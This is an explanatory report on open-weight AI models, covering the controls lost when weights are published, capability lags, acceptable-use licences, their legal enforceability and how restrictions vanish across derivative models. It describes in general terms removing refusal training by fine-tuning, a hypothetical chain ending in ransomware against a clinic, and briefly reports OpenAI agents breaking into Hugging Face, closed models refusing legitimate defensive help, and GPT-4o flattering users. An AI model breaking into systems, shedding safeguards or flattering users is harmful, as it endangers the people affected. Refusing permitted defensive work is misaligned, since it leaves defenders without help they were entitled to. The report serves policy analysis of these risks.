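# Acceptable-use terms, misuse liability and release thresholds for open-weight AI models

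## What publishing a model's weights changes

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish their main language models this way, and Amazon, Google and OpenAI have published some of theirs. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 run only on machines that the companies or their partners control. Once a model's weights are published, outsiders can keep, study and alter a copy, and the developer loses most of its power to stop them from using it for fraud, hacking or worse. Developers and governments have three main ways to limit such misuse: contract terms that forbid certain uses, legal liability for harm, and thresholds of dangerous capability above which the weights stay private. How well any of these can work depends on what the download includes.

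### What is in the file

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers in layer after layer, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Those other numbers are the weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights by adjusting them gradually to improve the results, and nearly everything the model can do is stored in them.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are used in any one step, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, in November 2026. At one byte per weight, they would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard disk, but running a model that size requires a cluster of specialised chips. Many smaller models run on a laptop.

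Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it privately, fine-tune it (train it further on examples they choose), merge it with a related model by combining the two sets of weights, or compress it to fit cheaper hardware. They can also pass on the original or an altered version, known as a derivative. They can do all of this without the developer's help or knowledge. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, identifies benefits of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), including private hosting with no data going back to the provider, a stable base that no provider can change or retire, and safety research that needs the weights themselves.

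Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. With weights alone, an outsider can test and change a model but cannot retrace how the developer made it. Fully open models do exist; a Swiss public consortium, for example, released weights, data and training code together. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, the body that sets the standard for open-source software, and found that none supplied the required account of training data. The definition also forbids restrictions on fields of use, so a licence that bans weapons work, for example, does not qualify, however much else the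 developer shares.

A closed model is one that people can reach only through a service run by the developer or by a host it has chosen. The developer can open the model at any time by publishing its weights, but cannot close it again afterwards. Moonshot AI, for example, offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and programming interface in October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November.

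### Which controls end at publication

A company that runs its own model has several ways to limit misuse, and publication affects them unequally.

| Control on a hosted service | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Account checks: the company learns who its customers are and turns some away | End. Anyone can obtain a copy, from the developer or from someone else |
| Filters: separate programs screen requests and answers | Become optional. The developer can supply them, and any user can switch them off |
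| Monitoring: the company searches usage records for signs of abuse | Ends, except for customers of a hosted version |
| Suspension: the company cuts off an abusive account | Ends, with the same exception |
| Updates: the company changes the model for everyone at once | Become optional. A corrected version reaches only those who install it |
| Withdrawal: the company takes the model out of service | Ends. Existing copies go on working |
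| Refusal training: the model itself learns to decline harmful requests | Travels inside the weights, and further training can remove it |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to illustrate the control a developer loses by publishing weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its main hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year it published gpt-oss-120b as open weights, and people were downloading that model more than three million times a month. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have issued a warning and a better model, but it could not have changed or withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

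Closed models are slightly less safe than this comparison suggests. Users can also prompt them into giving harmful answers, and some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, which can weaken their safeguards too. But a host that discovers this can still act, while the developer of an open-weight model mostly cannot.

Refusal training is the only safeguard that remains once a model's weights are downloaded, and it is weak. AISI says it is often easy to reverse for anyone with access to the weights. Casper and colleagues argue that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can only make removal harder. They count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Sometimes there is little to remove. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that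 K3.1 Pro, in its original state, refused none of AISI's hacking tasks.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to hold up better, since a later user then has to add the missing knowledge through further training. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which filtering out whole scientific fields gave more durable protection, and one in which filtering did nothing useful for gpt-oss. It is unclear whether filtering could work for hacking, because defenders need most of the knowledge that attackers want.

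### Who can still do what

Several parties usually stand between a model's training run and a harmful use. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop held with the code-sharing site GitHub, maps most of them.

The original developer chooses the training data, tests the model, and decides whether to publish it and under what licence. After publication, it can offer advice, filters and newer versions, but others may ignore them. A downstream modifier, meaning anyone who changes the published model and uses or redistributes the result, decides what further training to do, whether to repeat the safety tests, and which warnings and licence terms to carry over. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face decides which files to list. It can delete a page or require registration, but it cannot remove copies that people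 have already downloaded. Some hosting companies also run models for paying customers, whose use they can monitor and suspend. The deployer builds a model into a product and decides what data and tools the model can access, which actions need a person's approval, and what to log. The user decides what to ask for and what to do with the answer.

In a hypothetical case, a California company called Calder publishes Calder-1, a model that is good at writing and repairing software. The licence forbids using the model to attack computer systems and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to impose the same ban. Before release, Calder tested the model in the form it planned to publish, and the model refused nearly every request for help breaking into a computer system.

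A software firm in Lyon downloads Calder-1 and fine-tunes it on the firm's maintenance records to make an assistant for system administrators. The firm only wants a better tool, but the fine-tuning weakens some of the model's refusals, and nobody at the firm checks for this. The firm then posts the result, Calder-Ops, on a hosting platform with Calder's licence attached.

Next, an anonymous user takes Calder-Ops, trains away the refusals that remain, and posts the modified model under a new name without the licence. A few thousand people download it before the platform receives a complaint and deletes the page. By then a small company is renting out access to the model through a chat site that keeps no logs and doesn't require names. One of the site's users has the model find a way into the records system of a clinic in Ohio. The user then locks the files and demands a ransom, and the clinic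 turns patients away for nine days.

Calder learns of this from the news, if at all. If Calder-1 had been closed, the user's requests would have passed through Calder's filters and into its records, and Calder could have suspended the account. These measures might also have failed, but publishing the weights ruled them out. The Lyon firm's part raises a different problem, because it damaged the safeguards by accident. This is realistic, since Tse and colleagues note that ordinary, harmless training data can degrade them. Partnership on AI wants policy to treat such recklessness differently from deliberate misuse, but the clinic's losses came from both.

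*Responsibility follows control* (2026), an essay by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, proposes that each party should answer for the choices it controlled. Under this rule, Calder would answer for its testing and its decision to release, the chat site for running without logs, and the user for the extortion. The rule works well when several responsible people are involved, but less well when one person downloads the weights, removes their safeguards and runs them at home, because that person is modifier, deployer and user at once. The essay largely concedes this, acknowledging that for a model that made catastrophic harm much easier, release could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control.

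### How far open models trail closed ones

These questions are urgent largely because open-weight models are only months behind closed models. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable as of September 2026. K3.1 Pro has since taken the lead.

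Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. On 3 December it still led the open-weight field, with 337 points against 368 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, but a closed model had first matched its score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagships show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag for the first months of 2026 at four months on its own index. These figures count only models on public sale. Companies may reach a given level privately some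 time earlier, so the lag behind the best models in existence is probably longer.

For misuse, hacking ability matters more than a general capability score. In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The range reflects two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry an attack through many steps unaided, it matched one released nearly seven months before it. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it rests on fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no defenders.

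Two later estimates roughly agree. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier, though they warned that some scores rest on few tests. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) judged that the gap had "broadly held". K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new and better-protected networks, although neither model completed the hardest network. That makes the lag four or five months. AISI compared release dates, which gives a smaller number for the same pair of models than Epoch's method of counting back from October. Epoch's estimate also predates the release of K3.1 Pro's weights.

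AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to repair weaknesses, using the best closed systems, before similar ability becomes available without safeguards. The gap is only a few months, which is not long to repair a hospital's computers. Publishing a model's weights can still be dangerous even if a closed model reached the same level earlier. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos and monitors its use, but Moonshot can do neither with K3.1 Pro once the weights are out. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already make possible.

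### Three instruments and two kinds of disclosure

Use terms, liability and release thresholds apply at different times. The developer attaches an acceptable-use policy, a list of forbidden uses, to the licence, and people who download the model promise to follow it. In the Calder case, the firm in Lyon followed the terms, but the anonymous modifier deleted them.

Liability applies after the harm, when a court decides whether Calder, the Lyon firm, the platform or the chat site owes the clinic anything. The extortionist is also liable, but the police may never find them. Liability helps prevent harm indirectly, by giving a company that expects to pay for damage a reason to take more care before it publishes.

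A release threshold applies before publication, when the developer still has every control in the table. The developer or a government sets a level of dangerous ability in advance, and the developer does not publish the weights of any model above it. Of the three instruments, this is the only one that does not depend on finding someone to hold responsible after misuse. It is also the least selective, since it would have kept Calder-1 from the administrators in Lyon as well as from the extortionist.

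Thresholds need test results, but "disclosure" can mean publishing either those results or the weights. Capability disclosure means publishing what tests found about a model's dangerous abilities. A company can describe in detail how well its model hacks without releasing the weights, or release the weights and say little about testing. Casper and colleagues want openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights, because without it outsiders who have the model must still find out for themselves what it can do.

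## What acceptable-use terms forbid

An acceptable-use policy lists the uses a developer forbids. Some entries prohibit generating particular content, such as malware or harassment, while others prohibit use in a whole field, such as weapons production. A developer that puts the policy in a licence or terms of service presents it as binding, though courts may not always enforce it.

That separates a policy from a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's training, test results and intended uses. Many cards also list "out-of-scope" uses. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, points out that a card is not an enforceable contract and that licences generally don't refer to it. Microsoft's card for Phi-2, a small language model, put production use without prior evaluation out of scope. But Microsoft published the weights under the MIT licence,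 which lets people do almost anything with a work if they keep the copyright notice. A company that built Phi-2 into a product without testing it would have ignored Microsoft's advice, but would not have breached the licence by doing so.

Licences for open-weight models also contain clauses that protect the developer's business. In *Unlocking the Weights*, the law firm Cooley lists caps on volume, branding requirements and bans on using a model or its outputs to train a competitor. Alibaba's licence for Qwen-VL restricted companies with more than 100 million users. Meta's Llama licences, according to *The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), require products to display "Built with Llama" and distributed derivatives to have names that begin with "Llama". These clauses have little to do with misuse, but developers often put them in the same document as misuse restrictions. Of the 30 developers whose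 policies Klyman read, 22 prohibited either training other models on the outputs or building a competing service.

### Responsible AI licences

The idea of putting use restrictions in the licence of a freely shared model owes much to *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022). By then, companies and institutes had published dozens of ethical guidelines for AI, but nobody outside those organisations could enforce them, and legislation was slow. A developer worried about misuse could withhold a model, as OpenAI at first did with GPT-2 in 2019, but that also kept it from people with good uses for it. Contractor and colleagues proposed a less drastic approach based on ordinary intellectual property law.

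The owner of the rights in a work can exclude others from using it, or license some uses on conditions. Software companies had long set conditions on behaviour, such as allowing only internal use or use in certain countries. Contractor and colleagues proposed adding conditions drawn from AI ethics. A user who broke these conditions could face a claim for breach of contract, infringement, or both. The researchers acknowledge that the owner would have to detect the violation and then go to court or arbitration.

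BigScience (2022), the research collaboration that trained the language model BLOOM, wrote such a licence for BLOOM and then adapted it into a general one that other developers could reuse. Licences of this kind, known as responsible AI licences or RAILs, let people copy, modify and redistribute a model. Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must include the same use restrictions in the recipient's terms, and the recipient takes on the same duty. Without this condition, the restrictions would bind only the first person to download the model. Distributors can otherwise choose their own terms and charge money.

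In the hypothetical case of the clinic in Ohio, Calder's licence would have let the firm in Lyon sell Calder-Ops under its own contract, provided that the contract kept the ban on attacking computer systems. The anonymous modifier later failed to pass on that ban.

Even people who want to comply can find it hard to work out which terms apply to a model built from others. Klyman notes that there is no settled way to combine the policies of two merged models. Passing on every prohibition from both would be cautious, but the policies may word nearly the same prohibition differently. Training a new model on an old one's outputs raises a similar problem, since the new model may come with a different policy or none.

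### Why these licences are not open source

Every RAIL breaks the Open Source Initiative's rule against restricting fields of use, no matter how harmful the forbidden uses are. The initiative's definition of open-source software has included this rule since the late 1990s, and gives business and genetic research as examples of fields that a licence may not exclude.

One reason for the rule is that companies can cheaply build products from hundreds of open components when the usual licences are few and familiar. If every author added a list of forbidden purposes, somebody would have to read and reconcile all of them. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, complains in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that the restrictions in custom AI licences may be well meant but are "difficult to interpret". Open-source licences also leave it to the law, rather than developers, to limit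 how people use the work. Developers write their policies without input from users, and Klyman thinks their choices stem largely from their own legal, political and reputational risks.

Supporters of RAILs can answer that the law has gaps, and that a developer who expects a particular abuse shouldn't have to wait for a legislature to act. That argument is fair for new harms but weaker for fraud or extortion, which are already crimes.

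A newer licence, OpenMDW (short for open model, data and weights), follows the open-source view and lists no forbidden uses. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many shared software projects, released version 1.1 in May 2026. Ordinary open-source licences rest mainly on copyright, which may not cover weights because they are long lists of numbers that no person wrote. OpenMDW therefore grants, in a single file, whatever copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights the publisher has. Its most contentious clause ends the rights of anyone who sues claiming that the model materials infringe a patent or copyright.

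NVIDIA had licensed 19 models under OpenMDW by September, according to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026). The Linux Foundation submitted the licence to the Open Source Initiative for approval in August, and the public discussion reached more than 90 messages without a clear outcome. Fontana sees no compelling reason to prefer OpenMDW to Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that also allows use for any purpose.

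### What thirty developers forbade in 2024

Klyman's survey of 30 developers' policies is the fullest available, but it describes them as they stood in April 2024, more than two years ago. For each developer, he checked the terms of service on its website, then the licence of its main model, then any separate document that either of these made binding. He listed 127 distinct prohibitions and marked which policies contained each one, treating two as the same only if their wording was nearly identical.

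Misinformation and harassment were the most common categories, each appearing in 26 policies. Privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21. Far fewer developers mentioned political content (nine), medical advice (eight), weapons (seven) or surveillance (seven).

These counts of wording can mislead. All 30 policies forbade illegal content in general terms, so the nine that never mentioned child sexual abuse material still ruled it out. More than 40 of the 127 prohibitions concerned content that may already be illegal, so violating them may be an offence as well as a breach of contract. The prohibitions make more difference where the law doesn't already forbid the content, and developers disagreed more about these cases. Anthropic, OpenAI and seven other startups restricted political uses such as campaigning or lobbying, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not.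 AI21 Labs forbade posting its models' text automatically where more than 100 people might see it. Baidu and DeepSeek told users not to subvert state power or damage the honour of the state, in language taken from Chinese regulation.

The lists also varied in length, from 69 prohibitions at Anthropic to six at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which makes the Falcon models. Developers that published their weights had longer lists on average, with 24.5 prohibitions compared with 20 for those that did not. Klyman suggests that many of them had adopted the long standard list of a RAIL, and that a ban places little burden on a developer that cannot enforce it against individuals.

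The comparison is less reliable than it looks, because Klyman used the terms of a website or hosted service for four of the twelve open developers. Klyman lists 38 prohibitions for Mistral, but these applied to Mistral's own services, and people who downloaded Mixtral, its main model at the time, had not agreed to any of them. Mistral had published Mixtral's weights under Apache 2.0, and Klyman lists Mixtral separately among models with no policy.

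Developers revealed little about what happened when users broke the rules. Of 14 companies in a transparency exercise, ten gave some general information about enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave users reasons for enforcement decisions. Google reported that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

### The terms in force in 2026

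Several of the largest developers have since changed their licences.

| Model | Licence | What the licence restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | No purposes |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | Apache 2.0 | No purposes |
| DeepSeek's recent models | MIT | No purposes |
| Meta's Muse Glimmer (30 billion weights) | Apache 2.0 | No purposes |
| Meta's Muse Spark Open (816 billion) | Meta's own | Commercial use, free for "many developers" |
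| Alibaba's Qwen3.8 (27 billion) | Apache 2.0 | No purposes |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8 (2.4 trillion) | Alibaba's own | Commercial use |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | Moonshot's own | Hosting by larger companies, branding of large products, unlawful use |
| Stability AI's core models | Stability AI's own | Uses on a forbidden list; free use by organisations with revenue above $1 million |

Google's earlier Gemma models came with a list of prohibited uses, but Digital Applied's *Open-Source AI Landscape April 2026* (2026) classes Gemma 4 as permissive, along with gpt-oss and Z.ai's GLM-5. DeepSeek's early releases also carried use restrictions, but TechTarget reports that its newer ones have moved to the MIT licence. Klyman counted 44 prohibitions in Meta's Llama policy. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the card for an August 2026 model, gives the licence as Apache 2.0 and recommends that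 deployers add their own safeguards. However, the hosting company Baseten mentions a usage policy for Glimmer, so Meta may not have given up lists of prohibited uses entirely.

For its larger model, by contrast, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announces a new licence "with limited commercial terms", under which many developers pay nothing.

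Kimi K3, the July 2026 predecessor of K3.1 Pro, shows what a mainly commercial licence looks like. The text in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lets people use, modify and sell the model, and its only rule about purpose is that use must comply with applicable law. The other conditions concern money:

- A company that sells access to language models, and whose revenue together with its affiliates' exceeds $20 million over any 12 months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.
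- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

Neither condition applies to purely internal use or to access through Moonshot and its certified partners. The licence for the earlier Kimi K2 added only the display rule to the standard MIT text, as a side-by-side comparison in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* shows (Willison, 2026).

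The hosting clause does little against misuse because it mainly covers large platforms, which are the hosts most likely to keep records and suspend abusive customers. The newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The chat site in the Calder case, which was small and kept no logs, could have rented out Kimi K3 without an agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could use its agreements with the large platforms to insist on monitoring, but the licence doesn't commit it to do so.

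The big developers of language models are moving towards fewer use restrictions. Commercial restrictions are growing, but mostly on the largest models. Meta and Alibaba each released a small model under Apache 2.0 and kept commercial control of a big one. There are exceptions. GLM-5, with 744 billion weights, has a permissive licence, and Stability AI keeps both a revenue cap and a list of forbidden uses. RedMonk, which tracks 96 open and closed models, finds no clear direction in licensing as a whole. Its May 2026 count included 40 models that were open in some way, half of them under licences that the Open Source Initiative had not approved.

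Developers have commercial reasons to drop the lists. Klyman suggested in 2024 that cautious lawyers might steer customers towards models without use restrictions, and Fontana's complaint suggests that this happens. Dropping the lists probably makes little practical difference for crimes such as the attack on the clinic, which Moonshot's one-line rule covers as well as any list would. It matters more for lawful uses that some developers wanted to prevent, including certain kinds of surveillance and political persuasion.

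### Where the lists go wrong

Prohibitions are hard to write well because a short phrase has to separate harmful uses from useful ones that resemble them. Meta's policy for Llama 2 prohibited uses related to critical infrastructure, transport and heavy machinery if they risked death or injury, but didn't define these terms. Klyman observes that a robotics company using the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands could plausibly have been in breach.

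Bans on medical advice have the same problem. A flat ban stops someone from selling invented cancer cures, but it also stops a nurse from using the model to explain a discharge letter in plain language. The Llama 2 policy had a narrower rule against practising medicine without a licence, so a doctor could use the model but an impostor could not. People who ask about their own symptoms are not practising medicine, but an app that answers thousands of them every day might be. Klyman raises a related worry that bans aimed at drug dealers can also apply to charities that teach drug users how to reduce the danger.

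Developers change their minds about military use. OpenAI deleted a line forbidding "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024. Meta's policy for Llama also forbade military uses, but in November 2024 the company announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use the models. Meta could do this because a developer that writes a ban can waive it for chosen customers. The policy then worked more like a rule about whose armed forces could use Llama than a rule against military AI. Gemma 4 is licensed under Apache 2.0, so Google cannot use the licence to favour one army over another.

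Security work is harder still, because defenders and attackers often do the same things. A tester hired to find weaknesses in a clinic's systems may ask a model for the same intrusion code as an extortionist would. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face asked leading closed models for help, but their safeguards made them refuse. According to RedMonk, it defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model from Z.ai.

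A written term can separate authorised tests from attacks better than those refusals by the models did. A model usually has no reliable way to tell whether the owner of a computer system has agreed to a test. A licence can make that agreement the deciding fact by forbidding attacks "without the owner's permission", and a court can examine the evidence afterwards. An extortionist would then breach the licence even if they typed the same words as a tester who had permission.

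Few policies made a comparable allowance for people who attack the models themselves to find their flaws. Klyman cites a review of seven major developers, none of which gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter against disproportionate enforcement against such work. Some developers of open research models omit all use restrictions to avoid deterring it.

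## Whether acceptable-use terms can be enforced

A developer that discovers a breach of its acceptable-use terms can in principle ask a court to stop the use and award damages. Henderson and Lemley reported in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (December 2024) that, to their knowledge, no developer had tried. Developers had had many opportunities. For example, nearly all licences for open-weight image generators prohibited sexual images of people who had not consented, but many users made them anyway.

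Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that cost explains the lack of lawsuits, because some of these developers are among the largest companies in the world. They think the claims would often fail under American law, for four reasons:

1. A developer enforces the conditions of a public licence mainly through copyright.
2. Copyright probably does not cover model weights.
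3. Without copyright the developer needs a contract claim, and federal copyright law may override it.
4. Even a valid contract binds only the people who agreed to it.

### Copyright in the weights

If a copyright licence permits copying only on certain conditions, a person who breaks one of them is copying without permission. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court accepted this reasoning for open-source software. This strengthens the owner's position, because the owner can bring a copyright claim against anyone who copies without permission, including people who never read the licence.

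Enforcing licence terms through copyright has limits even for ordinary software. Courts distinguish conditions, which limit the permission to copy, from covenants, which are other promises in the licence that the owner can enforce only through a contract claim. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court looked for a link between the broken term and the rights that copyright gives. In the running example, Calder's ban on attacking computer systems concerns what people do with the model once they have it, so a court might well call it a covenant. Calder would then need a contract claim to enforce the ban, even if it owned a copyright in the weights.

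Henderson and Lemley think a developer probably owns no copyright in its model's weights. The US Copyright Office registers only works in which a human controlled and formed the creative elements. It compares a prompt given to an image generator to instructions for a commissioned artist, which don't make the customer an author. Training a model looks similar, because engineers choose the data and the method but an automatic process sets the billions of weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

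The best argument for copyright in weights is that people make many choices during training. Developers select and filter data, write sample answers, and keep adjusting a model until it behaves as they want. Researchers have trained models to take a particular side on political questions. A file of weights also resembles compiled software, which American courts protect against literal copying even though nobody typed its ones and zeros. Henderson and Lemley answer that compiled software translates a program that people wrote by hand, and that weights have no such original. They allow that careful, individual decisions about what to include might earn a copyright in a collection of training data, but they doubt that it would extend to a model trained on the collection.

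The reply seems strongest for a small model trained on examples that its developer wrote, and weakest for a huge one trained on most of the web. A developer could also claim that its weights contain copies of material it owns, but authors and publishers make much the same argument when they sue AI companies over training data, so few developers would want a court to accept it. The software that runs a model may well qualify for copyright, but users can usually switch to another program that reads the same weights.

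### Contracts without copyright

A developer with no copyright can still argue that a user accepted its terms and then broke them. Such a contract is fairly easy to form. Most American courts hold people to a website's terms if the site gave them reasonable notice. By 2024, Meta and Stability AI were requiring people to click to accept a licence before downloading models from their official pages.

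The harder problem is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Copyright law is federal, while contract law belongs to the states. Section 301(a) of the Copyright Act overrides any state-law right that is equivalent to copyright, and can do so even for material that copyright does not protect. Otherwise, a company could use a contract to restrict the copying of facts and ideas, which Congress deliberately left free for everyone to copy.

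American courts disagree about whether federal copyright law overrides contracts that restrict copying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court held that it does not override a simple contract between two parties, because such a contract is not equivalent to copyright. Many other courts follow that decision. The federal appeals court in New York took a different view in 2022, when it rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had breached the site's terms of service by copying transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court rejected the claim because Genius wanted the same control over copying that copyright would have given an owner.

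Judge William Alsup, of a federal trial court in California, went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). X Corp., which runs the social network X, had sued a firm for collecting and selling public posts. Alsup ruled that X was using terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people to build a "private copyright system" that conflicted with the one Congress had enacted. He distinguished these terms from a contract that two sophisticated parties negotiate.

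These disputes were about copying, whereas a ban on hacking or fraud is meant to prevent harm. Henderson and Lemley accept that this difference helps the developer. A claim can escape preemption if it requires proof of something that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim, and a court may see a rule against malicious code as protecting public safety. Alsup's reasoning could still threaten a ban on misuse, but he also thought that state privacy laws should survive preemption, and Henderson and Lemley argue that misuse terms should be treated the same way unless they disguise a commercial restriction. They expect preemption to be a much greater threat to bans on training competing models, which protect the developer's business.

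Section 301 is also American law, and a French court would have no reason to apply it to the firm in Lyon that adapted Calder-1. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the European Union's highest court held that EU database law did not stop a company from using a contract to restrict the use of an unprotected database, though national law might. The doubts about copyright in weights are less specific to America, and Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who raise similar ones under Canadian and EU law. The EU gives database makers a separate right that rewards investment rather than creativity, but it covers collections whose items people can consult individually, and a single weight means nothing by itself.

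### Who agreed to the terms

A contract binds only its parties, whereas copyright would apply to anyone who copied the weights. Relying on contract is a serious problem for open-weight models because their licences encourage people to pass them on. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the licence altered or missing, and that at least one outside website offered Stable Diffusion's image models without showing any terms. Responsible AI licences require distributors to pass on the restrictions. If a distributor fails to do so, the developer may have a claim against it, but probably has no contract claim against people who get the model from that distributor.

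Even the claim against the distributor may be worth little. The developer has to find the distributor, who may be one person with no money, and then show what the breach cost it. When an extortionist uses a model to lock a clinic's files, most of the loss falls on the clinic. The federal law against bypassing digital locks is unlikely to help either, since downloading public weights doesn't require bypassing one.

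Developers also have their own reasons to avoid court. Many collected training data from websites, sometimes against the sites' terms of service. A developer that won a case for strict enforcement of online terms could strengthen those websites' claims against it, while a loss could weaken everyone's terms, including its own.

However, a licence can affect behaviour without a lawsuit. A large company has assets to lose and lawyers who would often rather follow a doubtful term than test it. The evidence is indirect. Corporate lawyers' complaints about custom AI licences suggest that they take the terms seriously. The terms of Midjourney, which runs a closed image generator, also seem to have affected behaviour. While researchers were investigating whether image models would reproduce copyrighted material, those terms warned users whose infringement cost the company money that it would "come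 find You". Midjourney removed the warning after researchers complained that such terms discouraged their work. The people deterred were worried about being sued, and most of them probably should not have been deterred.

### How quickly restrictions disappear from view

People can agree to terms only if they see them. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often developers of derivative models keep restrictions visible. In October 2025 they collected the records of 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face. From tags, model cards and repository names, they extracted 1,033,781 links between a model and the one it was derived from, including links made by fine-tuning, merging and compression.

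The team then wrote a program to find use restrictions in each repository's licence. The program gave points for references to an acceptable-use policy, for named harms such as malware or surveillance close to words like "prohibited", and for mentions of licence families known to restrict use. If a repository named a standard licence without including the text, the program scored the standard text. Purely commercial limits did not count. The team tested the program on 200 licences that a person and GPT-5 had each labelled, with disagreements settled by discussion. It found 81 of the 89 licences with use restrictions and wrongly flagged three of the other 111.

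The main result concerns retention, the share of a restricted model's descendants that still show a use restriction. It halves about every 1.31 steps, where a step is one act of derivation. Starting from 100% for the original model, the share left after *h* steps is roughly

0.5^(*h*/1.31).

That gives 59% after one step, 35% after two, 20% after three and 2.5% after seven. These percentages come from a fitted curve, though the fit is close (R² = 0.98). All the major model families showed large losses, at somewhat different rates.

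Xu and colleagues also tested how often an outsider could work out a derivative's status from public records, using 133,812 descendants of 1,916 restricted originals. A model failed the audit if it or any of its ancestors had no identifiable licence, or if it merged restricted and unrestricted models without enough evidence to settle which terms applied. The auditable share was 0.38 after one step, rose above 0.5 at some points between steps two and four, then fell to 0.26 at step six and 0.09 at step seven.

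These shares are not points on the retention curve, because a derivative can pass the audit without keeping the restriction. One that replaced a restrictive licence with a permissive one can pass because an outsider can see the change. A derivative may also keep the restriction and fail because one of its other parents has no licence on record.

The researchers define the "governance horizon" as the first step at which the auditable share falls to 20% or below, and find it at step seven. The horizon is also step seven with a cut-off of 10%, and step six with 30%, but it is step one with 40%, because fewer than 40% of first-generation derivatives pass the audit. This low initial pass rate probably matters more than the horizon, since most derivatives are only a few steps from an original.

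Much of the loss comes from people leaving the licence field empty, and less of it from deliberate relicensing. Merges of a restricted model with an unrestricted one carried a permissive licence 6.6% of the time, compared with 4.5% for merges where every parent whose licence the program could score was restricted.

Xu and colleagues caution that a legal duty does not expire after seven steps. But if the terms are no longer attached to a model, someone who downloads it has probably not agreed to any, which leaves the developer with only an uncertain copyright claim.

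### Software packages and compulsory labels

To see whether all open sharing loses restrictions in this way, the team looked at PyPI, the main public library of Python software packages, where packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form. The team started from packages under the GPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share it under the same terms. They scored the licences of dependent packages from 0, for fully permissive, to 1, for the GPL and similar licences. The average fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through step five. It jumped at step six, but that figure is based on only 80 packages.

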